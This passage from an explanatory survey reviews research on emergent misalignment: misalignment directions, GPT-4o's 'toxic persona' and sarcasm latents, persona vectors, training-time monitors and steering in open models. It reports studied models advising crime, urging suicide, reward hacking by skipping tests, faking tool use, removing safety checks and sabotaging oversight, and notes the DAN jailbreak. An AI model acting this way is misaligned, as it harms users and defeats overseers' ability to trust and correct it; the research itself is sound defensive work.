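| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and its code version | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
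| Qwen | Medical advice and the code version of unpopular tastes | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Qwen rows suggest that the format of the data matters at least as much as its content. The datasets on dangerous medical advice and a fondness for bad music have little in common except that both consist of ordinary conversations, yet their directions agree at 0.80. The medical advice direction agrees less with the direction from a code version of the same data. The code format also produced less misalignment than the conversational one in every model and dataset that Li and colleagues tested, by 52.5% on average.

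They repeated the transfer test on Olmo. The version trained on bad medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers to the standard questions. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction at the same layer raised it to 15.28%, more than three times the starting rate.

The cosines make this rise hard to explain. If two directions have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.02, removing one leaves at least √(1 − 0.10²), or 99.5%, of the length of the other. The ablation therefore removed almost none of the medical direction, and something else along the insecure-code direction must have mattered. That direction might carry information that helps Olmo behave well. Or Olmo might get worse when any of many directions is removed at that layer. Removing a random direction would have helped test this, but Li and colleagues report no such control.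 The reversal also comes from only one model, which had a low starting rate. It shows that removing a direction found in one misaligned model can make another worse, but not that this happens often.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment has no general direction and spreads from the training data to prompts that the original model represents in a similar way. To test this, they took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and kept only prompts that a model told to be evil could answer harmfully. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged the activations to get a centre point. For each test prompt with activation h, they computed the distance to this centre c:

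distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

They then fine-tuned the model, asked it the test prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil each answer was. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of its answer averaged −0.73. This measure compares two rankings, and −1 would mean that closer prompts always drew more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the pattern did not arise because nearby prompts already provoked bad answers. Models instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern.

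The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged groups of up to 20 before correlating, which removes much of the scatter. They report the layer with the best result, although nearby layers also worked. The type of prompt may explain part of the correlation, since open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice, tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets and leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-ended prompts did not tend to lie closer to the insecure code dataset, so its results are cleaner evidence that distance itself matters.

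Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the standard questions, evilness changed a lot, but its correlation with distance was only between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models. The misalignment direction predicted evilness unevenly, with correlations of 0.34, −0.06 and 0.69. They also fitted a new direction for each model to predict evilness from the original model's activations, which gave correlations of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.75. A prompt's position relative to the training data is therefore informative, but a single distance leaves out much of that information.

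Two months earlier, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had reached a similar view by studying training dynamics, the original model and the data. They first tested whether a model could learn the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. As Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fitted risky financial advice more closely, its answers to broader questions became more harmful. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not prevent this. On tests with more than 200 questions, runs that fitted the data equally well or better differed in alignment by only 2 to 5 points out of 100.

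Predictions based on activations recorded before fine-tuning explained between 20 and 50% of the variation in questions' alignment scores after it. Questions therefore differ in how exposed they are to the effects of harmful training before it begins. But the original model cannot account for all of the variation, because the same question scores differently after training on different datasets.

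Finally, they compared how fine-tuning moved the activations for training and test prompts. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts in the original model moved more like them. At layer 32 of 64, a curve based on this overlap explained 83.9% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3.4% when they used random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26.3%. They also needed many directions to reconstruct the movement of the test prompts. The match improved steadily as they used more of the main directions in which the training prompts moved, and reached a cosine of 0.7 to 0.9 with 128 of them. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning shifts every prompt along one vector.

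These are correlations, but Bakman and colleagues intervened on the similarity, using a narrower kind of misalignment. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to share research data with other scientists. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. Their misalignment rate on privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, but stayed at or below 2% on the eight standard questions.

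The team had written the training and test questions with similar structures, and before fine-tuning, the models represented them similarly. To make these representations less alike, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the test questions from the activations of the training questions during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases, but it also made the training data harder to learn. The average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers, fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning. Weaker learning may account for part of the improvement, but the experiment supports the idea that this similarity helps misalignment spread.

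### Whether the results conflict

The results for advice data largely agree. Li and colleagues obtained 0.77 for medical and financial advice in Olmo, a different model family from the Qwen models in the earlier comparisons. They also found that the three advice datasets lie close together in the original model's activation space, while insecure code lies far away. If fine-tuning moves similar prompts in similar ways, nearby datasets should produce similar directions. Distance between datasets can therefore explain both the agreement that Soligo and colleagues found and the disagreement over insecure code. This explanation casts doubt on the broader claim that models learn the same direction from any harmful data.

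Bakman and colleagues applied the recipe to models with narrow faults in privacy, gender equality and physical safety and got directions nearly at right angles, so the recipe does not automatically produce high agreement. Steering the original models along these directions still produced misaligned answers more often than steering along a random vector. Different kinds of bad behaviour can therefore have separate directions that each affect what the model writes. But their models were not broadly misaligned, so the result does not show that broadly misaligned models lack a common direction.

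A low cosine between two directions is weaker evidence that they differ than a high cosine is that they agree. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-of-means methods aimed at the same behaviour. Their directions had a cosine of 0.80 in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, but −0.01 in a Qwen model with 9 billion. Directions from another family of methods were almost at right angles to both and still had comparable effects on behaviour. The cosine of −0.04 between the directions for medical advice and insecure code could therefore reflect other differences between the two sets of answers, such as the presence of code.

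There is some evidence that insecure-code models share a representation of harm with the others. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets: the three kinds of advice, insecure code, and harmful legal and security answers. In a preliminary analysis, classifiers trained to detect harmful behaviour from one model's activations also worked well on the other models. A classifier can ignore stylistic differences that do not help predict harm, whereas a difference of means includes them all. But the classifiers may rely on a representation of harmful text that every model inherited from the original Qwen, in which case their success would not show that fine-tuning changed the models in the same way.

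The six models also differed in how they described themselves. When Weckauff and colleagues showed them descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which they resembled, the advice models chose the misaligned one in 96 to 100% of trials. The insecure-code, legal and security models always chose the aligned one, yet they also gave harmful answers. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted only the most harmful, that answer was harmful for 65% of questions with the insecure-code model, 92% with the legal model and 97% with the security model. Within each model, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment, so two models could share the direction for harmful behaviour but differ on the one for self-assessment.

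The training method may also have contributed to the disagreement over insecure code. Soligo and colleagues used low-rank adapters, whereas Li and colleagues changed all of Olmo's weights, training for three passes through the medical advice but only one through the insecure code. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full fine-tuning on insecure code barely misaligned Qwen2.5-32B. If the fully fine-tuned Olmo also gave few misaligned answers, its direction would be based on a small and unrepresentative set of them.

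A fairer test would train the same base model separately on advice and on insecure code, using the same kind of adapter. It would extract a direction from each model's prose answers only, and compare ablating each direction with ablating a random one. Qwen2.5-32B would be a suitable base model because Drake and Eberstadt misaligned it with a rank-one adapter trained on insecure code. Until someone runs such a test, an auditor has good reason to try a direction from one advice model on another with the same base, but should not expect it to work on a model trained on code.

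## June 2025, persona features inside GPT-4o

A difference-of-means direction separates misaligned answers from aligned ones but comes with no description of what it represents. In the same month that Soligo and colleagues reported such a direction, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to search GPT-4o for directions they could interpret by reading the texts that activate them. Some auditors in Anthropic's blind auditing game had also used sparse autoencoders.

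### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method rests on two hypotheses set out in a paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability. The first is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The second is that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. If both are true, an activation vector is a mixture of a few directions out of a very large number, and the autoencoder has to identify which ones.

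It has two parts. The *encoder* gives every latent a score for the activation vector h, and a rule called TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The *decoder* multiplies each remaining score by that latent's own direction and adds up the results:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here z is the list of latent activations, b is a learned offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. Training adjusts both matrices to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, and they label the latents after training.

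Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero, let the encoder score each latent by its dot product with h, and let k be 1. For h = (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the third, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is h. Without the third latent, the best available reconstruction would be (0, 4).

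Other autoencoders limit the number of active latents with a penalty. The one in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), for example, minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

so that every active latent has a cost. With TopK, researchers set the number directly. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million latents and k = 64, so about one latent in 33,000 was active at any token.

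In a dictionary this large, many latents may stop activating. OpenAI counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and added a second term to the training objective. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a similar term, which trains unused latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss, so that the unused latents can become useful again.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They ran 136 billion tokens of pre-training text through the base model and collected the residual stream activations at its middle layer. They chose pre-training data because they expected the representations that govern how a model generalises to form during pre-training. They then used the same autoencoder on every fine-tuned model, so each latent had the same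 direction in all of them.

They also needed a range of misaligned models to compare. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The team fine-tuned all of GPT-4o's weights on each dataset separately, and on secure and insecure code.

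Training on wrong answers in any of the areas made the models broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. On the 44 test questions, eight of the models trained on wrong answers had misalignment scores between 56% and 71%, compared with 20% for the insecure-code model and 0% for the original GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a blog post about the work, describes a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the model's first three were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

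The researchers measured each latent's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by their average increase in activation across nine models: the insecure-code model and the eight trained on obviously wrong advice. A latent's number is its rank in this list.

Such a list shows what changed, but a latent can become more active without affecting the answers. Steering tests whether a latent affects them. Sampling and grading answers for all 2.1 million latents would have been impractical, so the team kept the top 1,000. They added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and looked for those that produced the most misalignment. For the most promising ones, they raised the strength as far as their 10% limit on incoherent answers allowed, and they ended up with ten latents.

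Finally, they interpreted the ten latents by finding the passages that activated each one most strongly in two public collections, one of web text and one of chatbot conversations. They read these passages themselves and also had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, describe them. The table shows their labels and GPT-4o's misalignment score when it was steered with each latent.

| Latent | Label | Text that activates it | Misalignment when added to GPT-4o |
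|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | 57% |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes | 43% |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reported speech with a sarcastic tone | 38% |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter | 23% |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | 15% |
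| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises | 9% |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Prose of mixed genres | 8% |
| #249 | Understatement | Fiction that plays down what happens | 7% |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences | 6% |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | 6% |

None of the nine latents that rose more than #10 is among the ten, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The last few effects are small, and chance may account for part of them because the team selected the ten as the best of 1,000 on the same questions, but chance can hardly account for 57%.

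### The toxic persona and the sarcastic ones

Latent #10 is most active on quotations from people or characters whom the context establishes as morally questionable. OpenAI's examples include a wartime transcript in which a German pilot laughs about shooting at a crowd in a market square, and fan fiction in which a character plots to trap the hero into marriage. In chatbot conversations, the latent is also strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and especially on those that assign the model a character, such as the well-known prompt that tells ChatGPT to be "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the latent, the model answered like a comically evil villain.

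Wang and colleagues call latent #10 a persona feature because it tracks a type of speaker. Many of the ten latents stay active over long stretches of a document, and the words on which they activate most strongly often have no obvious link to their labels.

Three of the sarcasm latents, #89, #31 and #55, also seem to track a character. Latent #89 activates on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, such as an article that recommends ignoring global warming. In chatbot conversations, all three are most active when a user has told the assistant to be sarcastic. Their directions are more similar than those of random latents, but not similar enough for the three to be the same feature.

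Sarcasm's role in misalignment makes sense given the training data, because someone on the web who confidently recommends never seeing a doctor is often joking. Models trained on obviously wrong answers activated the sarcasm latents, #31 and #55, more and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong ones. The subtle data tended to activate the understatement latent, #249, instead.

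### Steering in both directions

The researchers tested cause and effect by both adding and subtracting the direction of latent #10. Adding it took the original GPT-4o from 0% to 57% misaligned answers. Subtracting it made all the models trained on insecure code or bad advice less misaligned. It almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model but left more of it in the one trained on bad legal advice. The rejected candidates serve as a rough control, because steering would not have singled out ten latents from 1,000 if adding any direction of this size made GPT-4o malicious.

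The added steering vectors were large, up to about half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer. OpenAI describes steering as something of a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning, which can change behaviour more subtly. At steering strengths that produced misalignment, answers sometimes ended abruptly or became incoherent.

Steering with a single latent also did not reproduce the pattern of misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. On a wider set of 179 prompts covering several kinds of misbehaviour, adding latent #10 made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts 54% of the time but led to no false answers on a test of factual accuracy. Adding latent #31 led to false answers 22% of the time, while the models trained on wrong advice gave them in 61 to 92% of cases. Fine-tuning must therefore do more than strengthen the toxic persona.

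Misalignment also involves latents whose activation falls. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest, #−1, responds to explanatory and consumer-advice writing on the web with a tone like ChatGPT's. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding it back to the misaligned models reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every model. All the other latents that restored alignment made the answers less coherent.

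However, subtracting these latents from the original GPT-4o had only a limited effect. The post concludes that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it. Losing the helpful character is apparently not enough to make GPT-4o malicious, though restoring that character can suppress a malicious one.

### Latent #10 as an early warning

The change in latent #10 completely separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in this set. Wang and colleagues also separated them using activations on one prompt instead of 44. Part of this success was expected, because the nine models trained on insecure code and obviously wrong advice had been used to rank the latents. The models trained on subtly wrong answers and on correct answers are a fairer test because they were not used in the ranking, and the latent classified them correctly too.

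The team trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total, to find out how little bad data latent #10 can detect. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples (300) were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment became noticeable at 25% bad data for health advice (a score of 5.8%), but only at 75% for code (0.7%).

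The latent's activation rose at a smaller share of bad data than was needed for the test questions to detect misbehaviour. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment does not follow one model from a warning to later misbehaviour. The 5% model might be harmless, in which case the rise would be a false alarm about its behaviour but still a useful hint that something is wrong with the data. Or it might misbehave in ways that the 44 questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues later found that a version of GPT-4o trained mostly on insecure code passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt requested a coding format.

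A test on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded, gives better evidence that the latent can detect hidden misbehaviour. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheat, for example by modifying or skipping the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a control trained on honest solutions. The model also behaved worse than the control on other tests. It pretended to have used tools it didn't have in 17.8% of cases, against 6.6% for the control, and removed safety checks in 45.7%, against 22.9%.

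Those extra tests use only prompts and outputs, so an evaluator without access to the activations could have caught the same behaviour, but the latent would have given an evaluator a reason to run them. The latent also roughly indicated the kind of fault. Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 increased sabotage of oversight but not false claims about tools. A different latent, active on stories of one character deceiving another, was better at increasing those false claims.

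Latent #10 also helped distinguish emergent misalignment from another problem that produces similar replies. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers and code written by people sometimes produced malicious-looking replies, even when the data were harmless. One model trained on ordinary Python functions suggested that a user with a trespassing neighbour urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. These replies appeared alongside garbled ones, and almost vanished when the team excluded models that exceeded its limits for incoherence. Latent #10 was not very active in the models fine-tuned on this human-written data, which supports the researchers' view that the effect is separate from emergent misalignment.

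All these tests start from a latent that the team had already linked to misalignment. To see whether someone without the 44 questions could have found it, the team ranked the latents again by how much their activations rose on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Latent #10 ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the top-activating passages for the top 100 latents would therefore have seen all four, but would still need a test that elicits the behaviour to confirm that the latents affect it.

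### Realignment in about 35 steps

Misalignment in GPT-4o was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the insecure-code model, which had a misalignment score of 17.7%, and continued training it on secure code in batches of four examples. The score fell to 4.1% after 10 steps and was 0.1% after both 30 and 35. The remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to the insecure code, reduced the score to 0.5% in 35 steps. The team named this *emergent realignment*.

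Two results give reason for caution about how few examples are enough. Rao and colleagues later found that a similar recovery in Qwen largely disappeared once the good answers were as short as the bad ones. In the wider tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The latents help explain how the two kinds of corrective training differ. After training on health advice, latent #10 became less active but did not return to its starting level, and this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good data from the same subject apparently undoes more of the original training, while good data from another subject mainly stops the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects. The two models had almost the same misalignment score, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would have missed the difference.

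### Why training might amplify a character

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters during pre-training, including malicious and sarcastic ones, because the web is full of them. Fine-tuning on bad advice trains the model to make such advice more likely, and one way to do this is to strengthen a character who would give it. That character also has views on crime, power and other people, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

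If the account is right, strengthening the character should by itself help with the training task. To test this, the team added latent #10 to the original GPT-4o and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every wrong-advice dataset and rose on nearly every correct one. The changes were small, less than 0.1, but they mean that training could reduce the loss on wrong advice by activating this latent alone. The researchers acknowledge that it remains unclear how fine-tuning comes to activate it.

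Some evidence for the account comes from a training experiment rather than from activations. The team used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another model graded its answers and gave high scores to wrong advice or vulnerable code. Although a score carries far less information than a written example, and o3-mini had no malicious text to imitate, it became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the model already represented.

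In its reasoning, the original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT, whereas the retrained versions occasionally referred to a "bad boy persona", an "edgy persona" or "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned such personas more often than those rewarded for correct ones, though in fewer than one in ten pieces of reasoning. This suggests that the personas may have influenced the models' answers, but a model can name a persona without that persona controlling its answer.

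If training can strengthen a bad character, it should also be able to strengthen a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replacing 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. A version trained this way across many subjects also resisted later fine-tuning on unsafe medical answers better than a comparison model. These results fit the persona account, but the study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show that the same latents are responsible.

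Evidence also suggests that the text a model is trained on influences which characters it can adopt. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse. They also found that documents about aligned AI might have the opposite effect.

### Tracing a bad answer inside one model

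Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had a set of questions that brought it out, and could recognise it with a grader. They could also compare the model before and after brief fine-tuning on one narrow subject, so the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most. Longer and more varied training would alter many other latents, and might change the model so much that an autoencoder trained on the base model no longer described it well.

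Sparse autoencoders also have a mixed record elsewhere. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford University, lists criticisms including that training them is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. In this case, Wang and colleagues found them faster to work with than simpler methods because the latents immediately provided hypotheses to test.

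Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, addressed two of these limits. Both had worked on the original study. They wanted a method that needs no earlier copy of the model and that looks for latents that caused an answer instead of latents that merely changed. For a given answer, they estimated how much less likely it would become if they reset one latent's direction to its average level. The estimate at each token of the prompt is

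δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation at that token, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes as a changes. Suppose g·d = −0.2, a·d = 5 and ā·d = 1. Then δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so resetting the latent should raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the answer less likely. A latent scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes this answer more likely. The gradient is computed only once per answer, whereas resetting two million latents in turn would take two million runs. However, the formula assumes a straight-line relationship between activation and loss, which can be badly wrong over a large change.

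They applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers from prompts that sometimes drew a good answer and sometimes a bad one, then ranked the latents by the difference in δ within each pair. Compared with the top 100 latents ranked by change in activation, the top 100 in this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and had a larger average effect.

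A second model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the analysis on 148 pairs of its answers, and the same latent, which they call the "provocative" feature, ranked first. It responds to heated political argument, and the words most closely aligned with its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Adding this direction to well-behaved models raised misalignment by 53 percentage points in the first case and undue endorsement by 40 points in the second.

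Flattering a user and threatening humanity surprisingly share a top latent. This complicates the persona account, because the two faults are not obviously traits of one character. The latent may instead represent a dramatic, over-the-top style that makes many kinds of bad answer more likely.

### What only OpenAI could do

The 2025 study depended on access that no outside group had. Wang and colleagues could read and change GPT-4o's activations and train the autoencoder on its base model, using that model's pre-training text. They also had smaller models from the GPT-4o family. Among these, misalignment generally increased with size once the models were large enough to be coherent.

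They also used "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers, the helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so safety training neither caused nor prevented the effect. Under reinforcement learning, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Before any fine-tuning on wrong answers, the helpful-only GPT-4o unexpectedly scored 7% for misalignment, and in about half of the misaligned answers it told users with ordinary problems to kill themselves. The team found this through prompts alone, but only OpenAI had access to the model.

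A customer with access to the fine-tuning API could have repeated other parts of the work. OpenAI released its test prompts, graders and code for generating the datasets, so outsiders could check that bad advice misaligns GPT-4o and that a little good data reverses it, but not the findings about latent #10. Although the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the evidence that a toxic persona drives misalignment in GPT-4o still comes entirely from OpenAI.

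## 2025 to 2026, looking for persona features in open-weight models

Only OpenAI can examine the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, but anyone can look for similar features in models with public weights. Some researchers prompted these models to show a trait and recorded how their activations changed. Others used sparse autoencoders for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

### Persona vectors

In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a researcher asks a model the same questions under two opposing system prompts (instructions the model reads before a conversation starts). For the evil vector, *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists prompts that tell the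 model to show malice and focus on harming people, each paired with a prompt to be ethical and helpful.

Twenty questions and five wordings of the instruction give 100 answers for a trait. A judge model discards any answer that is incoherent or fails to follow its instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of remaining answers:

v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

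Soligo and colleagues needed a misaligned model to find their direction, but this recipe uses only the original model, so a developer can prepare the vector before any fine-tuning. The vector is also labeled from the start, because the researcher chose the trait. But the recipe finds only traits that someone thought to name, and the model has to act out the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure sometimes fails to extract a vector, though one from a related fine-tuned model can still work.

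This early work used small models. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the two models in a follow-up by Chen and a co-author, Andy Arditi. To find out whether fine-tuning has changed a trait, a researcher measures how far the average activation has moved along the vector:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / |v|

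*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the fine-tuned model showed the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that steering confirmed that the vectors affect behaviour, since adding a vector induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment.

### How well the vectors track fine-tuning

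*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests the evil vector in more detail, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers saved a copy of each model every ten training steps and called a copy dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They fitted a formula to predict the misalignment rate from the shift, then applied it to runs on new datasets. It missed 8 of 217 dangerous copies (3.7%) and flagged 64 of 251 safe ones (25.5%). The AUROC was 0.939.

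One likely reason for the false alarms is that harmless training also moves the activations. Across seven trait directions, training Llama on safe answers to the extreme sports questions moved its activations 72% as far as training on dangerous answers did. Yet no model trained on the safe answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.46% of the time.

Using all seven directions, which included honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, cut the errors to four missed copies and five false alarms. This improvement depended on a flexible prediction method; with the simple linear method used for the evil vector, the seven directions had an AUROC of 0.936, no better than evil alone. Even the best version gave little early warning. It raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6% line in only four of 24 dangerous runs, and at the same saved copy in 16.

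Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors to screen data before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with false versions of 12 recent news events. For each event, they had a model write two datasets that asserted the same falsehood. The model wrote one after being told to state the false version and never admit it was false, and the other after reading a coherent story in which the false version had happened. The training data did not include these prompts.

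Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on the first dataset caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the second for 11 of the 12 events, but the two datasets scored about the same on all eight persona vectors tested. Both scored higher than true versions of the same text on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected falsehood but not how much misalignment training would cause. Ordinary text filters detected even less. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset.

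### Steering during training

A third proposed use is *preventative steering*, which adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the activations already contain the trait, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce it. Tang and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning models to hallucinate. At the highest steering strength, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still scored 77.3% for hallucination, but its compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The hallucination vector had a larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Part of this improvement may have come from undoing damage caused by the hallucination data. With the sycophancy vector, however, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run.

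Drake and Eberstadt did the opposite, subtracting their misalignment direction while fine-tuning all of Qwen2.5-32B's weights on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%, while subtracting random vectors of the same size did not raise it. They take this as a warning that removing a direction can backfire. A possible explanation, following the reasoning behind preventative steering, is that the subtraction makes bad advice harder to produce, so training strengthens the direction to compensate, and the extra strength remains once the subtraction stops. Nadaf points out that in the same paper, ablating the direction lowered misalignment.

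### Sparse autoencoders on four open models

A persona vector shows that a model has a direction for evil, but OpenAI claimed that a search through millions of latents, with no trait chosen in advance, leads to a toxic character. The closest open test of this claim is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026).

The researchers fine-tuned four models with rank-32 adapters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. For each model, they also trained a control on good answers in the same subject. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 16.67% to 35.00% of the time, and the controls did so at most 0.42% of the time.

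The team then ran the same 44 prompts as OpenAI, but compared each harmful version with its control, whereas OpenAI had compared its fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o. Using a control removes changes that come merely from training on medicine or law.

Averaged over the three subjects, only 7 to 27% of the latents changed, depending on the model and layer. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the 200 that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these latents were unrelated to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure or particular words. But in all four models, the rising latents included ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and the falling latents included ones for refusal, responses to a crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. These patterns were clearest in the middle layers.

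The researchers picked about 30 promising latents per model and added each one's direction to the well-behaved control model. They kept to OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherent answers.

| Model | Misaligned after harmful fine-tuning | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Misaligned when steered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.42 to 35.00% | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% |
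| Gemma 2 9B | 16.67 to 27.50% | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.92 to 27.08% | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.74 to 26.67% | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% |

The jailbreak latent in Gemma 3 closely resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. It activates when users try to make the assistant "uncensored" or "evil", and steering with it makes the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. The other models have no such obvious counterpart among their top latents. Gemma 2's three strongest latents each produced a different fault on the same question: declarations of world domination, rigid views on gender, and rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

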